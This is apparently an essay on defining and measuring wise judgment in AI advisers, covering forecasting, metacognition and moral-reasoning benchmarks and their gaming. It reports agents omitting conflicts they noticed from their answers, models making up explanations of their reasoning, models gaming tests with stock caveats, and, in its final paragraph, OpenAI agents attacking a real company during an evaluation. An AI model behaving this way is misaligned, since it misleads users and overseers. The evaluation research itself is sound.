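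Thane Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* (2024), defines wisdom as rules of thumb about when to trust one's other rules of thumb. Suppose someone reading in bed at one in the morning thinks fifteen more minutes will do no harm. She thinks the same after each chapter, and at 6:40 she is still reading. If she is in the same situation a week later, the wise thing is to remember how that estimate turned out and switch off the light. Wisdom in this sense means reaching a conclusion that looks right, then considering how conclusions of that kind usually turn out.

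Ruthenis also sketches this in symbols. If *X* causes *Y*, an ordinary rule of thumb works backwards from a desired result to the action that would produce it, which he writes as *Y → X*. A wise rule takes that rule as its input and predicts what will actually happen to someone who uses it, or *(Y → X) → Y*. He applies the same scheme to interpreting observations, but says this half seems off to him.

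Ruthenis's definition includes some things that aren't wise. For example, a weather service might run a program that subtracts two degrees from forecasts for valleys because its main model predicts temperatures that are too high there. The program fits the definition because it corrects one rule with another. The definition also leaves out people who get it right immediately, such as a nurse who sits quietly with a frightened patient and has no first conclusion to correct. Second thoughts can also be wrong. "The market knows better than I do" is usually a wise rule, but it sometimes fails, so people need a further rule about when to trust it, then another about when to trust that one, and so on. Manley, one of the competition's judges, thought Ruthenis had captured one thing that wise people characteristically do, and that it was important enough to study in its own right.

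Only Cotton-Barratt's definition describes a result. Johnson, Laine and Ruthenis describe ways of thinking, and their definitions can serve as hypotheses about which ways of thinking prevent large errors. A developer needs both, because without a definition of the result she can't tell whether a way of thinking is worth training.

### What psychologists include

Philosophers have debated wisdom for millennia, but models of it based on data about people are recent. Johnson and colleagues review the main ones. The table's last column applies each model to an AI adviser, a use its creators did not have in mind.

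| Model | What wisdom is | What an AI adviser would need |
|---|---|---|
| Balance theory | Using knowledge and skill for the common good, by balancing one's own interests with those of others and society, in the short and long term | A full account of who gains and loses, and when |
| Berlin model | Expertise in important and difficult matters of life, including knowledge of human nature and sensitivity to context, differing values and uncertainty | Broad knowledge of people and a sense of where knowledge ends |
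| MORE model | Psychological resources, such as managing uncertainty and reflecting openly, that help people cope with life's challenges | A way to learn from its own past cases |
| Common wisdom model | The shared core that emerged from a survey of wisdom researchers: metacognition joined to moral concern | Habits of self-checking, and concern for the people affected |

The models have four skills in common: sensitivity to context, intellectual humility, balancing interests and combining perspectives. Most also make concern for other people central, but the definitions by Cotton-Barratt, Laine and Ruthenis do not.

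Definitions of wisdom differ on how rare it is. In the Berlin model, as *Notes on Wisdom* summarises it, wisdom is a truly superior level of knowledge, judgment and advice. Johnson and colleagues reject the idea that wisdom belongs to a small elite, and hold that most people have moments of both wisdom and folly. Examples for an AI model to learn from are scarce if only a few people are wise, but plentiful if most people are sometimes wise. In the second case, someone has to separate the wise examples from the foolish ones.

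### One decision, four recommendations

Suppose a parliament has thirty days to vote on a bill that would let AI systems own property, sue and refuse deletion. Researchers disagree about whether any existing system is conscious. The prime minister can consult four AI advisers, one built on each definition of wisdom.

The adviser built on Cotton-Barratt's definition compares the worst mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the systems have interests the law should protect, *R* the harm of wrongly refusing rights, and *G* the harm of wrongly granting them. Granting has the lower expected harm when *pR* is greater than *(1 − p)G*, that is, when *p* is greater than *G / (R + G)*. This threshold is 10 per cent if wrongly refusing is nine times as bad as wrongly granting, and 90 per cent if the reverse is true. *R* and *G* are unknown, so the adviser looks for a step that limits the harm from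 either mistake. It recommends a two-year ban on deletion, during which developers must store every system they retire. It advises against property rights for now because they would be hard to take back.

The adviser built on Johnson and colleagues' definition first considers how to make the decision. It notices that two sensible rules conflict here, "don't act when in doubt" and "protect anyone who may be suffering". It spends most of the month on hearings with consciousness researchers, developers and opponents of the bill, and reports how uncertain it still is. Johnson and colleagues suggest, as one strategy for AI systems, a bias towards inaction when an action risks harm by some people's standards. If the hearings settle nothing, that bias favours voting against the bill.

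Laine's adviser looks for precedents. Companies can own property and sue, but human officers act for them and are responsible for what they do. Guardians act for children, and animal-welfare laws protect animals without giving them property. The adviser recommends a limited legal status for AI systems, modelled on that of companies, with a named person responsible for each system. But a company, unlike an AI system, can't copy itself a million times overnight, so the precedent may be misleading. Laine thinks past lessons are of limited use for AI, and suggests that AI models could help by simulating how various parties would respond to a policy.

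Ruthenis's adviser reasons that if everyone knew this parliament decides such questions in thirty days, under pressure from users who feel sorry for their AI systems, companies would build systems that plead. It also considers who would make the next decision. Ruthenis imagines a pacifist who is offered a million dollars for each pill that makes him 1 per cent more willing to kill. He plans to stop after ten, but by the time he decides about the eleventh, the pills will have made him more violent. Similarly, AI systems with property could pay for political campaigns, so the bill might change who decides on the next one. The adviser tells the prime minister to refuse the deadline. It wants parliament to first set a test for rights that developers can't pass simply by changing what a system says about itself.

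The prime minister now has four different recommendations. A good human adviser might combine them, but a month is short and different work comes first under each definition. Cotton-Barratt's definition can help her choose the recommendation that best limits the large mistakes. To do this, she needs some view of how bad each mistake would be.

### The objection that wisdom is too vague

The prime minister's problem seems to support the reader who avoided Wei Dai's subject as too broad. If people who have thought hard about wisdom would build advisers that disagree this much, a developer trying to train "wisdom" doesn't know what she is training.

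She can work on named skills instead. Gabriel Recchia, who won $3,000 in the competition, proposed collecting examples that teach or test four of them: finding errors, breaking a task into parts, noticing when small errors are adding up, and recognising misleading statements. She could use Johnson and colleagues' six strategies in the same way. Two people who disagree about what wisdom is can still agree on whether an adviser's answer mentioned the main argument against its own recommendation.

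This reply works for most day-to-day development, but a skill can have a technical name and still be vague. Another prize-winning entry proposed training language models in "cross-context deduction", which it described as especially useful for philosophy. Manley found that the paper used both "context" and "deduction" in two senses. For people, "context" meant roughly a field of inquiry or a source of information, while for language models it meant the text the model is currently processing. Evidence that human philosophers draw on many fields therefore doesn't show whether models need to connect separate pieces of text.

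A list of skills can also be incomplete. A training programme can improve every skill on the list while the model still answers the wrong question, like Cotton-Barratt's clever plan that no longer serves its purpose. Developers therefore need to test whole decisions occasionally, as well as separate skills. The vagueness of "wisdom" is a good reason to avoid it as a training target, but not to give up the work.

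### The objection that every definition carries contested values

The recommendation in the rights bill calculation depended on *R* and *G*, and careful thinking will not make a libertarian and a utilitarian give them the same values. Johnson and colleagues see the same difficulty in trying to give AI systems the right values, since people disagree about whether happiness or liberty matters more. They add that today's values may be wrong anyway, and propose giving AI systems the right strategies instead. On this view, people with opposed aims can all want an adviser that accounts for its own limits and considers opposing views.

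The proposal depends on whether people in different cultures recognise the same strategies as wise. The survey behind the common wisdom model suggests that researchers largely do, but researchers are an unusual group. Igor Grossmann, a psychologist who wrote the paper with Johnson, has said in correspondence that he has evidence from a wide range of countries. In most of the cultures he studied, people think that a wise decision relies chiefly on deliberation. This is encouraging, but what people call wise may differ from what prevents disasters. The Christian, Muslim and Jewish philosophers who ranked wisdom so highly are weaker evidence of agreement across cultures than they seem, because they all inherited Greek philosophy.

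People who share these strategies can still disagree about values. Everyone may favour deferring to people who know more, but some cultures expect people to defer to their elders, and in those cultures Daphne's visit to her junior colleague could look like weakness. A bias towards inaction favours whoever benefits from the present law. Balancing interests causes the most trouble in the rights case, because the adviser must first decide whose interests to balance. It has already accepted much of the case for the bill if it includes the AI systems, and rejected it if it leaves them out.

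So the objection is partly right. Developers can work on the shared strategies without first settling what is good. They can't remove values from the advice, but they can make them visible. An adviser could tell the prime minister that on one view of the harms it would support the bill if the chance of consciousness were 10 per cent, and on another only if it were 90 per cent. She would then know which moral question her choice depends on.

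### The objection that nobody can check intuition

Laine lists "hard to verify" among the features that distinguish wisdom from intelligence. In the commentary AI Impacts published with the results, Manley treats this as a reason for caution, since people might blindly trust an AI system whose wisdom they can't easily check.

Manley also doubts that stored experience is what makes a judgment wise. One arrow-maker may follow the inherited method because she knows that generations have improved it and that she is unlikely to do better alone. Another may follow it out of superstition. Both rely equally on stored experience, but Manley thinks the first is wiser because she clearly understands why the method deserves trust. Many inherited ideas have never helped anyone and survive only because they spread easily.

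In reply, Laine can point to manioc, a South American root that slowly poisons people unless they prepare it by a long traditional process. Suppose a sceptic asks why she should bother, and hears only that people have always done it this way. She tries just boiling the root, finds that nobody falls ill, and persuades her friends to do the same. Twenty years later they sicken and die, and nobody connects this with the change in cooking. Her careful, explicit reasoning led to a worse decision than following a tradition that nobody could explain. Laine considers "people tried things until something worked" a perfectly good reason to trust a practice.

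But the manioc tradition had a track record, since the people who followed it stayed healthy. An adviser on the rights bill has no such record, because no parliament has faced the question before. Most of the decisions for which people want wise AI are also new, so outsiders can check only the adviser's reasons. Requiring reasons may not rule out much wisdom. Ruthenis agrees that people usually hold wise rules as hunches or common sense, but argues that with enough effort someone can make them explicit.

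Recent work that Johnson and colleagues cite suggests that models often make up explanations of how they reached an answer. The prime minister can still check whether the facts in such an explanation are true and whether the conclusion follows, but she can't rely on it to learn whether the model had some other motive for its advice.

After reading the competition entries, Manley was more hopeful that AI systems could become wise but more hesitant about wanting them to, and he wondered whether wisdom was the right goal. He thought systems that support human reasoning were more promising, and these need not be wise themselves. One entry, for example, proposed an AI-made map of the philosophical literature that would show which objections nobody has answered. He made a possible exception for systems that reason carefully and openly about human values. His criticism is a strong objection to any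 definition that treats mystery as part of wisdom, but a much weaker one to Cotton-Barratt's, which allows hidden reasoning without requiring it. A developer using that definition can add the requirement that reasons be open to inspection.

### The claim that no machine can be wise

Some critics think that choosing a definition is pointless because machines can't, even in principle, be wise. Intelligence, they say, is the ability to break things into parts and work within a given description of the world, while wisdom is the ability to notice when that description is wrong. Some of them take this contrast from the writer Iain McGilchrist, who links it to the two halves of the brain. They argue that a computer only ever handles descriptions, such as text or grids of pixels, whereas living beings are in contact with the world itself and can check their descriptions against it. On this view,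 more computing power will produce more intelligence but never wisdom, so people will have to supply all the wisdom themselves.

This argument combines a claim about experience with a claim about performance. If wisdom by definition requires a living being's experience, no machine is wise, but the prime minister still needs to know whether a machine's advice would keep her from a terrible mistake. The claim that machines will always fail to notice when a description is wrong is a prediction that researchers can test.

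Ruthenis made a prediction of this kind in 2024, arguing that language models hold a huge store of ready-made concepts but can't derive new ones, and so can't do philosophy on their own. He limited this claim to language models. He expects any generally intelligent AI to become wise, because checking one's own ways of deciding helps with almost every plan. Johnson and colleagues are less sure about current designs. They think training alone may never bring these models to a human level of metacognition, just as no amount of listening to people will make a squirrel talk. Developers would then have to change the design, and they suggest several ways to do so, such as adding a separate part that monitors the rest of the system.

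Nobody has shown that machines can be wise, but those who rule it out in advance have not identified a mistake that every machine must make. Even if they are right, Manley's point applies, because a tool can help a wise person without being wise itself.

### A checklist for a usable definition

The objections leave Cotton-Barratt's definition standing, with some repairs. For AI development, wisdom can mean judgment that avoids large errors, including errors of delay, in novel, ambiguous or high-stakes situations, and that comes with either a track record or reasons that other people can examine. Someone who prefers a different definition can check it against these conditions:

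- It names the decisions it is for. A definition that suits family quarrels may not suit a vote on AI rights.
- Some clever, well-informed answers fail it. Otherwise "wise" is only another word for "capable".
- People with opposed politics can apply it to the same answer and usually reach the same verdict.
- An adviser that always recommends waiting does badly when waiting causes harm.
- A reckless gamble that happens to succeed doesn't count as wise, and a careful decision that meets with bad luck doesn't count as foolish.
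- It states whose interests matter and how bad each kind of mistake would be, or makes clear that the user has to decide this.
- Where there is no track record, it requires reasons that outsiders can check.
- It applies to what a system does, whether or not the system has any experience of its own.

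## Measuring wise judgment in language models

The best measure of wisdom would count the large errors that a model's advice prevented. Researchers can rarely count these, so they measure abilities that should help a model avoid large errors. They have plenty of ground truth for some of these abilities and almost none for others. For example, they can check a forecast against what happened, but they have to rely on opinions to score advice on a family quarrel. Tests with little ground truth tend to be closer to the decisions people worry about, but they also make it easier for a model to score well without good judgment.

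### Forecasting

In a forecasting test, a model estimates the probability of some event, such as a central bank cutting interest rates by June. Once the outcome is known, testers usually calculate the Brier score, *(p − o)²*, where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The average squared errors that Kanke reported for models' predictions about experiments were Brier scores.

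Exaggerating doesn't improve the expected score. If a model's estimate of an event's probability is *q* but it reports *p*, its expected score is *q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²*, which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*. The score also combines two skills, calibration and resolution, which *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses to compare teams of models. Calibration means that events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Resolution means giving high probabilities to the events that happen and low ones to those that don't. Suppose half of 100 events happen. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, and scores 0.25. Another says 90 per cent for fifty events, of which 45 happen, and 10 per cent for the other fifty, of which 5 happen. She is also perfectly calibrated,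 but her higher resolution lowers her score to 0.09.

In 2024, language models still forecast less accurately than people. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) lists scores from that year on ForecastBench, a public forecasting test on which lower scores are better. The best model working alone scored 0.136, members of the public 0.121, and superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, 0.096. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that a system built around language models and a search tool was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. The system's developers did the comparison themselves, and they call ForecastBench relatively easy. Other results from 2025 were worse. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a test on 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market, in which leading models were systematically overconfident.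 Most of them did worse than simply quoting how often such events happen.

A model can score well on forecasting questions by copying the crowd's forecast. When testers showed that forecast to the best model of 2024, its score improved from 0.136 to 0.122 (lower is better), almost matching the public's score. Using the crowd's forecast is sensible, but the improvement isn't evidence of the model's own judgment. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov therefore score how much a model improves on the market's forecast. They expect an improvement of only 0.01 to 0.03 on busy markets, so testers need many questions to tell skill from luck.

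The answer to a forecasting question may also be in the model's training data. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* cites research finding that telling the model to ignore what happened doesn't solve this, because its forecasts still differ from those of a model that wasn't trained on the answer. The safest questions are about events that haven't happened yet.

Good forecasting is only part of making wise decisions. A model might correctly predict that companies will respond to a law on AI rights by building systems that plead. But someone still has to think to ask that question and decide how much the answer matters.

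### Knowing what one does not know

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) defines metacognitive sensitivity as how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose two students each answer 100 questions. Ana gets 90 right and says she is 90 per cent sure of every answer. She is perfectly calibrated, but her teacher can't use her confidence to find the ten mistakes. Ben gets only 60 right, but he has perfect metacognitive sensitivity because he is sure of exactly those 60 and unsure of the rest.

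Psychologists separate this skill from knowledge of the subject with the M-ratio, which is *meta-d′* divided by *d′*. *d′* measures how well someone does the task, and *meta-d′* measures, on the same scale, how well their confidence tracks their mistakes. Someone with a *d′* of 2 and a *meta-d′* of 1 has an M-ratio of 0.5, so their confidence is much less informative than their performance on the task would allow. Liu and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how well models do. Some studies find behaviour that resembles reflection, while others find that models' confidence is still a poor guide to their mistakes.

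A wise adviser also has to act on its doubts. An agent that reports 40 per cent confidence that it has found the right folder, and then deletes the folder anyway, is not using its confidence estimate. In *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) count monitoring as metacognition only if the system can use it to evaluate or control what it does next.

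Mineault and colleagues asked the leading models of late 2025 for a web page on which people could practise three chess endings. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, but often included positions that are impossible in chess. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had already loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions, but didn't use it for that.

*Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of agents. The researchers tested five pairings of a model with agent software, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenHands. They first asked each model questions without any help, to find out what it believed. Then they gave the agents tasks with conflicting evidence. Some contained two contradictory passages, while others were long research tasks on which the model had started with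 a confident but wrong belief. For comparison, the agents also did tasks without such conflicts.

GPT-5 then read the records of the agents' work and judged whether each agent had noticed the conflict. Sun and colleagues also checked whether the agent had taken a new step to resolve it and, if the final answer was wrong, whether it had warned the user that it was unsure. The agents often noticed a conflict but didn't mention it in their final answer. They attached a warning to about 38 per cent of their wrong answers in the pairings and tests with the lowest accuracy, and to less than 10 per cent in those with the highest. Claude Code was very good at noticing conflicts on one web-research test but often left them out of its wrong answers. The agents usually had time to follow up, because the disputed answers mostly came up in the first tenth of a run.

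Sun and colleagues then added a short instruction asking the agents to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On one research test, the share of GPT-5's wrong answers that came with a warning rose from 1.6 to 60.7 per cent. Its accuracy fell from 30.1 to 23.2 per cent, though Sun and colleagues didn't test whether this fall could be due to chance. GPT-5 could therefore express doubt when asked but rarely did so by default, and asking may have made it less accurate. Each agent program ran with only one or two models, so the study can't show whether the models or the programs caused the lack of warnings. Newer models may also behave differently.

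An agent can score 100 per cent on the warning rate by ending every answer with "I may be mistaken", because the rate counts only wrong answers. The measure of noticing is stricter because it includes tasks without conflicts. It is the F1 score, *2PR / (P + R)*, where *P* is the share of the agent's alarms that are correct and *R* is the share of real conflicts it notices. But if half the tasks contain a conflict, an agent that raises the alarm every time has a *P* of 0.5 and an *R* of 1, and still scores 0.67. Testers should also report how often an agent warns users about answers that are right.

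The same precaution works for tests of whether a model asks before acting, which Sun and colleagues didn't include. Testers could write 50 requests that lack a crucial detail, such as which of two patients called Smith needs the medicine, and 50 that are complete. The score would be the share of incomplete requests on which the model asks a question, minus the share of complete requests on which it does. A model that always asks would score zero, and so would one that never asks.

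### Consistency across reworded dilemmas

Even when a moral dilemma has no agreed answer, some details clearly shouldn't affect the answer given. If a nurse asks whether to report a colleague's mistake with a patient's medicine, the advice shouldn't change because she adds that her neighbour's dog died that morning. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites research by Shaw and colleagues (2026) in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in cases with little ambiguity.

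However, a model that always advises the nurse to report would be perfectly consistent, so testers also need to change details that matter, such as whether the hospital already knows about the mistake or whether the colleague has made the same mistake three times. To score well, the model must ignore irrelevant details like the dog and take account of the earlier mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that models are too uniform in their moral reasoning. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gave models six moral dilemmas and classified their reasons using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. Every model scored above 0.90 out of 1 for consistency across dilemmas, while the paper puts people well below 0.60. It concludes that models lack sensitivity to context. That could explain the consistency, but the stages classify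 reasons rather than decisions, and someone who always appeals to fairness can still reach different decisions in different cases. Counting how often decisions change would test the claim more directly.

Another weakness of written dilemmas is that the writer has usually left out everything irrelevant, so the model doesn't have to work out what matters, which may be the hardest part of a real decision. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested whether this affects how competent models appear by comparing six models with 22 people on 12 short cases. Zhu and Lazar, one of whom also worked on that study, report that raters judged the models at least as good as people under favourable conditions, but that irrelevant factors could shift the models' judgments. A realistic test would hide the important facts in a long file of emails, as they would be in an office.

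Models can also learn the published versions of a test. For example, a published question might include an irrelevant detail about a neighbour's dog, while a new version has a nurse mention a broken heating system, which is just as irrelevant. A model that ignores the dog but changes its advice because of the heating system has learned the published question without learning to ignore irrelevant details in general.

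### Tests of reasoning habits

People who work on AI for epistemics call tests of good reasoning habits, such as even-handedness, admitting mistakes and describing opposing arguments fairly, "epistemic virtue evals". To test even-handedness, a tester could show a model a study which finds that a higher minimum wage reduced employment, and ask for its weaknesses. In a separate conversation, the tester would ask the same question about the same study with the result reversed. The methods are identical, so a fair critic should find the same weaknesses. If the model lists six in one case and two in the other, the conclusion is affecting its standards.

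A model can pass this test by reciting "small sample, no control group, possible bias" about everything. It can also learn to treat all claims as equally doubtful, which would be unwise when one claim rests on a trial of 30,000 patients and the other on an anecdote. The test therefore needs some pairs in which one side is stronger, and the model should say so.

Most published work scores a wider range of habits with checklists. The largest such test is *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), for which 53 people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. One dilemma is about a friend who has cooked an unappealing meal to show that they care. A criterion might be that the answer considers the friend's feelings, or that it explains how to weigh kindness against honesty. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for a very harmful feature, to +3, for an essential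 one. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the weights determine the score.

Chiu and colleagues checked whether their criteria favoured one conclusion. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote good essays defending opposite choices. The two groups of essays had average scores of 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a significant difference. This suggests that people with opposed views could use the same criteria. In a separate set of 150 cases, the researchers asked models to reason within five moral theories. The leading models of 2025 favoured some of these theories, such as Kant's ethics of duty and utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare.

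Checklists reward long answers, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Chiu and colleagues therefore added a harder version that multiplies the score by 1,000 and divides it by the average length of an answer in characters. A model whose answers average 2,000 characters keeps half its score. But the formula doubles the score of a model whose answers average 500 characters, so a model could score higher by leaving out explanations that a user needs.

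Zhu and Lazar found a bigger problem. By the benchmark's own rules, criteria should describe what most good answers would include, but 44 per cent were too specific. They had one language model rewrite these criteria and another review the changes. With the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 out of 100. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than the original results suggested.

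Their results also suggest that the test gives too little credit for weighing considerations well. After the rewriting, Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, scored 89.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write the checklists themselves, Opus 4.6 covered 89.0 per cent of what the philosophers had listed, and the far smaller Mistral 7B covered 85.7 per cent. Small models may really be good at moral analysis, but it seems more likely that naming the relevant considerations is easy. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that checklists can't properly test whether a recommendation follows from the argument. A model could mention the friend's feelings, the value of honesty and the risk of food poisoning, and then recommend reporting the friend to the police.

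### Life dilemmas, humility and perspective-taking

Psychologists often measure wisdom by asking people about themselves. Researchers have given similar questionnaires to models, which is easy but tells us little. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a 20-item scale on which a model earns points for claiming that it examines its own thoughts, and another on which it earns points for claiming that it keeps its emotions to itself. *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) asked nine families of models to complete a questionnaire about dilemmas. The models averaged 90.4 out of 100 for practical wisdom, the highest of their scores on five virtues. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to measure improvement.

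*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compared claims of intellectual humility with decisions. Models and human experts assessed cases of neurodevelopmental disorders and completed a self-report scale of intellectual humility. The models averaged 41.4 on the scale and the experts 29.0. In both groups, those who claimed more humility didn't make more consistent decisions. Training a model to do well on the scale might therefore only teach it to describe itself as humble.

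It is better to give someone a dilemma and score what they say about it. In *Modeling Wise Decision Making* (2025), 100 people talked through moral dilemmas presented as pictures. The researchers scored their answers for five components of wisdom, including humility and perspective-taking, and gave each decision a wisdom score and a confidence score.

Johnson and colleagues recommend something similar for AI. They considered reusing psychology experiments, but descriptions of many are in models' training data, so testers would have to keep the structure of each problem and replace its content. The experiments also tend to give little context and record only the final choice. Asking experts to assess a model's explanations would evaluate its reasoning, but testers would need to turn the experts' opinions into numbers.

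Johnson and colleagues propose starting with tasks that psychologists already use to measure wise reasoning in people. The model would get a detailed social dilemma, or a choice between values that have no common scale, and reflect on what to do next. Human raters would score its answer against criteria fixed in advance, and other models could replace them if the models' scores matched theirs. Johnson and colleagues also want to test models on dilemmas that AI agents will face themselves, such as whether to carry out a request that may be unethical. Published results for language models on the human tasks are hard to find, so the most direct test of wise reasoning remains largely untried.

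Suppose two sisters disagree about who should pay for their father's care, and one asks a model for advice. Raters might give points for admitting ignorance, considering the other sister's view, imagining how the quarrel could develop and looking for a compromise. A model can earn most of these points with stock phrases such as "I don't know the whole story" and "your sister may see this differently", and still advise her to empty her father's bank account. To catch this, testers could add that the other sister has been stealing from their father. If the model still recommends splitting the bill equally, it is repeating balanced language without weighing the facts of the case.

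### The problem of scoring the process

Johnson and colleagues want testers to judge how a model reached its answer as well as the answer. Scoring only the outcome gives credit for risky choices that happen to turn out well. Scoring the process avoids this, but testers can't observe it directly, and a model's stated reasons may be made up. Chiu and colleagues scored the models' written reasoning, but for closed models such as OpenAI's GPT series they usually had only a summary of it.

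Testers can check whether a model's stated reason affects its recommendation by removing that reason and asking again. For example, if a model recommends delaying a new drug because there has been only one small trial, testers can describe five large trials instead. If the model still recommends delay, it had some other reason or none. This test doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it works only when testers can change the stated reason without changing the rest of the case.

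Testers can also score actions. Sun and colleagues checked whether an agent did anything new after noticing a conflict, such as running another search. This is harder to fake than a statement of humility, but their measure doesn't assess whether the new step was useful, so a pointless search would also count.

Mineault and colleagues suggest collecting more data on how people think, for example by recording them as they talk through a problem or tracking their eye movements. This would show which facts they considered and when they changed their minds. But for most tasks, nobody knows which intermediate steps are correct. A test that rewards human-like steps would also penalise a model that had found a better method. Johnson and colleagues ask how people would recognise AI wisdom that exceeded their own, and leave the question open.

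### Ratings by lay people, experts and other models

The easiest way to score advice is to ask people whether they like it. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 20 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", his *New York Times* column. GPT-4 had an example of Appiah's writing to imitate. The raters were 100 members of the public, 69 business students and 17 experts, including academics and clergy, and none of them knew who had written which advice.

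The raters found both sources about equally useful. When they had to choose, they picked GPT-4's advice 57 per cent of the time. The experts picked it 55.5 per cent of the time, but only 11 experts made this comparison, so the result is compatible with no preference. Meincke and colleagues collected these ratings in 2023, so they are out of date as a measure of what models can do. They still show that advice from a fairly early model could satisfy people with relevant training.

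A further experiment with 642 people shows that ratings of advice can depend on whether people know its source. Participants favoured the human expert in 53.2 per cent of their choices when they knew which advice came from the AI, but in only 46.3 per cent when they didn't. Users' ratings also matter commercially, which gives developers another reason to make advice pleasing.

Raters often disagree, so testers need several of them. A rater's reliability is the share of the variation in their scores that reflects differences all raters would see, as opposed to personal taste or mood. If one rater has reliability *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* similar raters:

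*R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)*

Suppose one rater's reliability is a low 0.3. With three raters, reliability rises to 0.9 / 1.6, or about 0.56. With nine it is 0.79, and with ten 0.81. A tester who wants a reliability above 0.8 therefore needs ten raters for every answer, or 4,000 ratings for 400 answers. The formula assumes that the raters' individual errors are unrelated, so ten raters who discuss every answer with each other don't count as ten.

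Highly reliable ratings of wisdom can still mostly measure how well the advice is written. Suppose that 30 per cent of the variation in one rater's scores comes from features that all raters respond to, and 70 per cent from personal quirks. Of the shared 30 points, 10 come from how wise the advice is and 20 from how well written it is. Averaging ten raters' scores reduces the variation from quirks from 70 points to 7, so the reliability is 30 / 37, or 0.81. But wisdom accounts for only 27 per cent of the variation in the averaged scores, and good writing for 54 per cent. Adding more raters would never raise wisdom's share above a third.

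Experts can share mistakes too, and they often disagree about the right answer. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from one professional's judgments. It needed a definite answer for each training case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, it could predict what its trainer would advise. In *MoReBench*, pairs of experts agreed well, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they were judging whether an answer met a criterion, so their agreement doesn't show that the criterion was good.

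Using models as raters saves money but makes shared errors harder to notice. Sun and colleagues compared AI judges from three companies and found strong agreement on whether agents had noticed conflicts and warned users. Three human annotators agreed with each other in 76 per cent of cases on noticing and 85 per cent on warnings. The figures for models and humans use different statistics, so they aren't directly comparable. Even if the models agree more than people, they may do so because they learned from similar text. Testers should regularly compare AI judges with people, especially on wise answers that are badly written and poor answers that are well written.

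### A minimal test battery

A developer could start with five tests and report their results separately. Combining them into a single "wisdom score" would let a large gain on an easy test hide a loss on an important one.

| Test | What to record | Signs of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of events that haven't happened yet | Brier score, compared with past frequencies and the market's forecast | Forecasts closely follow the market, and get worse where there is no market |
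| Tasks with missing or conflicting evidence | Warnings on wrong answers minus warnings on right ones; questions about incomplete requests minus questions about complete ones | Nearly every answer has the same caveat |
| Dilemmas in several versions | How often advice stays the same after irrelevant changes, and how often it changes after relevant ones | The model does well on published versions and worse on new ones |
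| The same evidence with opposite conclusions | Differences in the number and seriousness of objections | The model repeats stock objections, or treats strong and weak evidence alike |
| Whole decisions, with the author hidden | Average score from ten people with opposed views, for answers of similar length | AI judges' scores rise but people's don't, or scores rise only with better writing |

The first four tests need several hundred items each. With 400 items, a measured percentage has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way, so a rise of 2 points means little. Testers should keep some items secret and replace them regularly. If a model improves on the public items but not on the secret ones, its developer has probably trained it for the test.

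It also helps to run every test on an obviously unwise program, such as one that adds "experts disagree" to each answer and always recommends waiting. If that program scores well, the test needs fixing before anyone uses it to compare serious models. A small, old model is another useful comparison, as Zhu and Lazar's results with Mistral 7B show.

Johnson and colleagues think that no test before release can replace real-world experience, so developers should introduce models slowly. During this period, testers could check a model's advice to users for large mistakes once the outcomes are known. If users had followed disastrous advice from a model with excellent scores, the developer would know that the tests had missed something important.

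## Testing whether wisdom is separate from general intelligence

Even if each new model does better on these tests, a developer can't tell whether her work on wisdom caused the improvement, because the models also got better at everything else. A funder can't advance wisdom separately if it always rises with general capability. Cotton-Barratt therefore asked which kinds of training help with wisdom, and how much more they help with it than with other reasoning.

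"Separate" can mean three different things here:

- Separable in concept: a person or machine can be intelligent without being wise.
- Separable in measurement: wisdom scores vary in ways that capability scores don't account for.
- Separable by intervention: some kind of training raises wisdom by more than its effect on general capability would explain.

The funder needs wisdom to be something an intervention can change separately from general intelligence, and a correlation can't establish that. Among children aged four to fourteen, taller children tend to know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age, but vocabulary lessons teach words without making anyone taller. Among adults, height and vocabulary are only weakly correlated, but no lesson will change an adult's height. So correlated traits may respond to different interventions, and a trait that varies independently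 may not respond to any.

The claim that wisdom and general intelligence are separate concepts is the easiest to accept. A clever plan can defeat its own purpose, and if wisdom is largely stored experience, as Laine thinks, a quick learner with little experience will lack it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company during an evaluation, which illustrates skill without judgment but doesn't prove that they are separate abilities.

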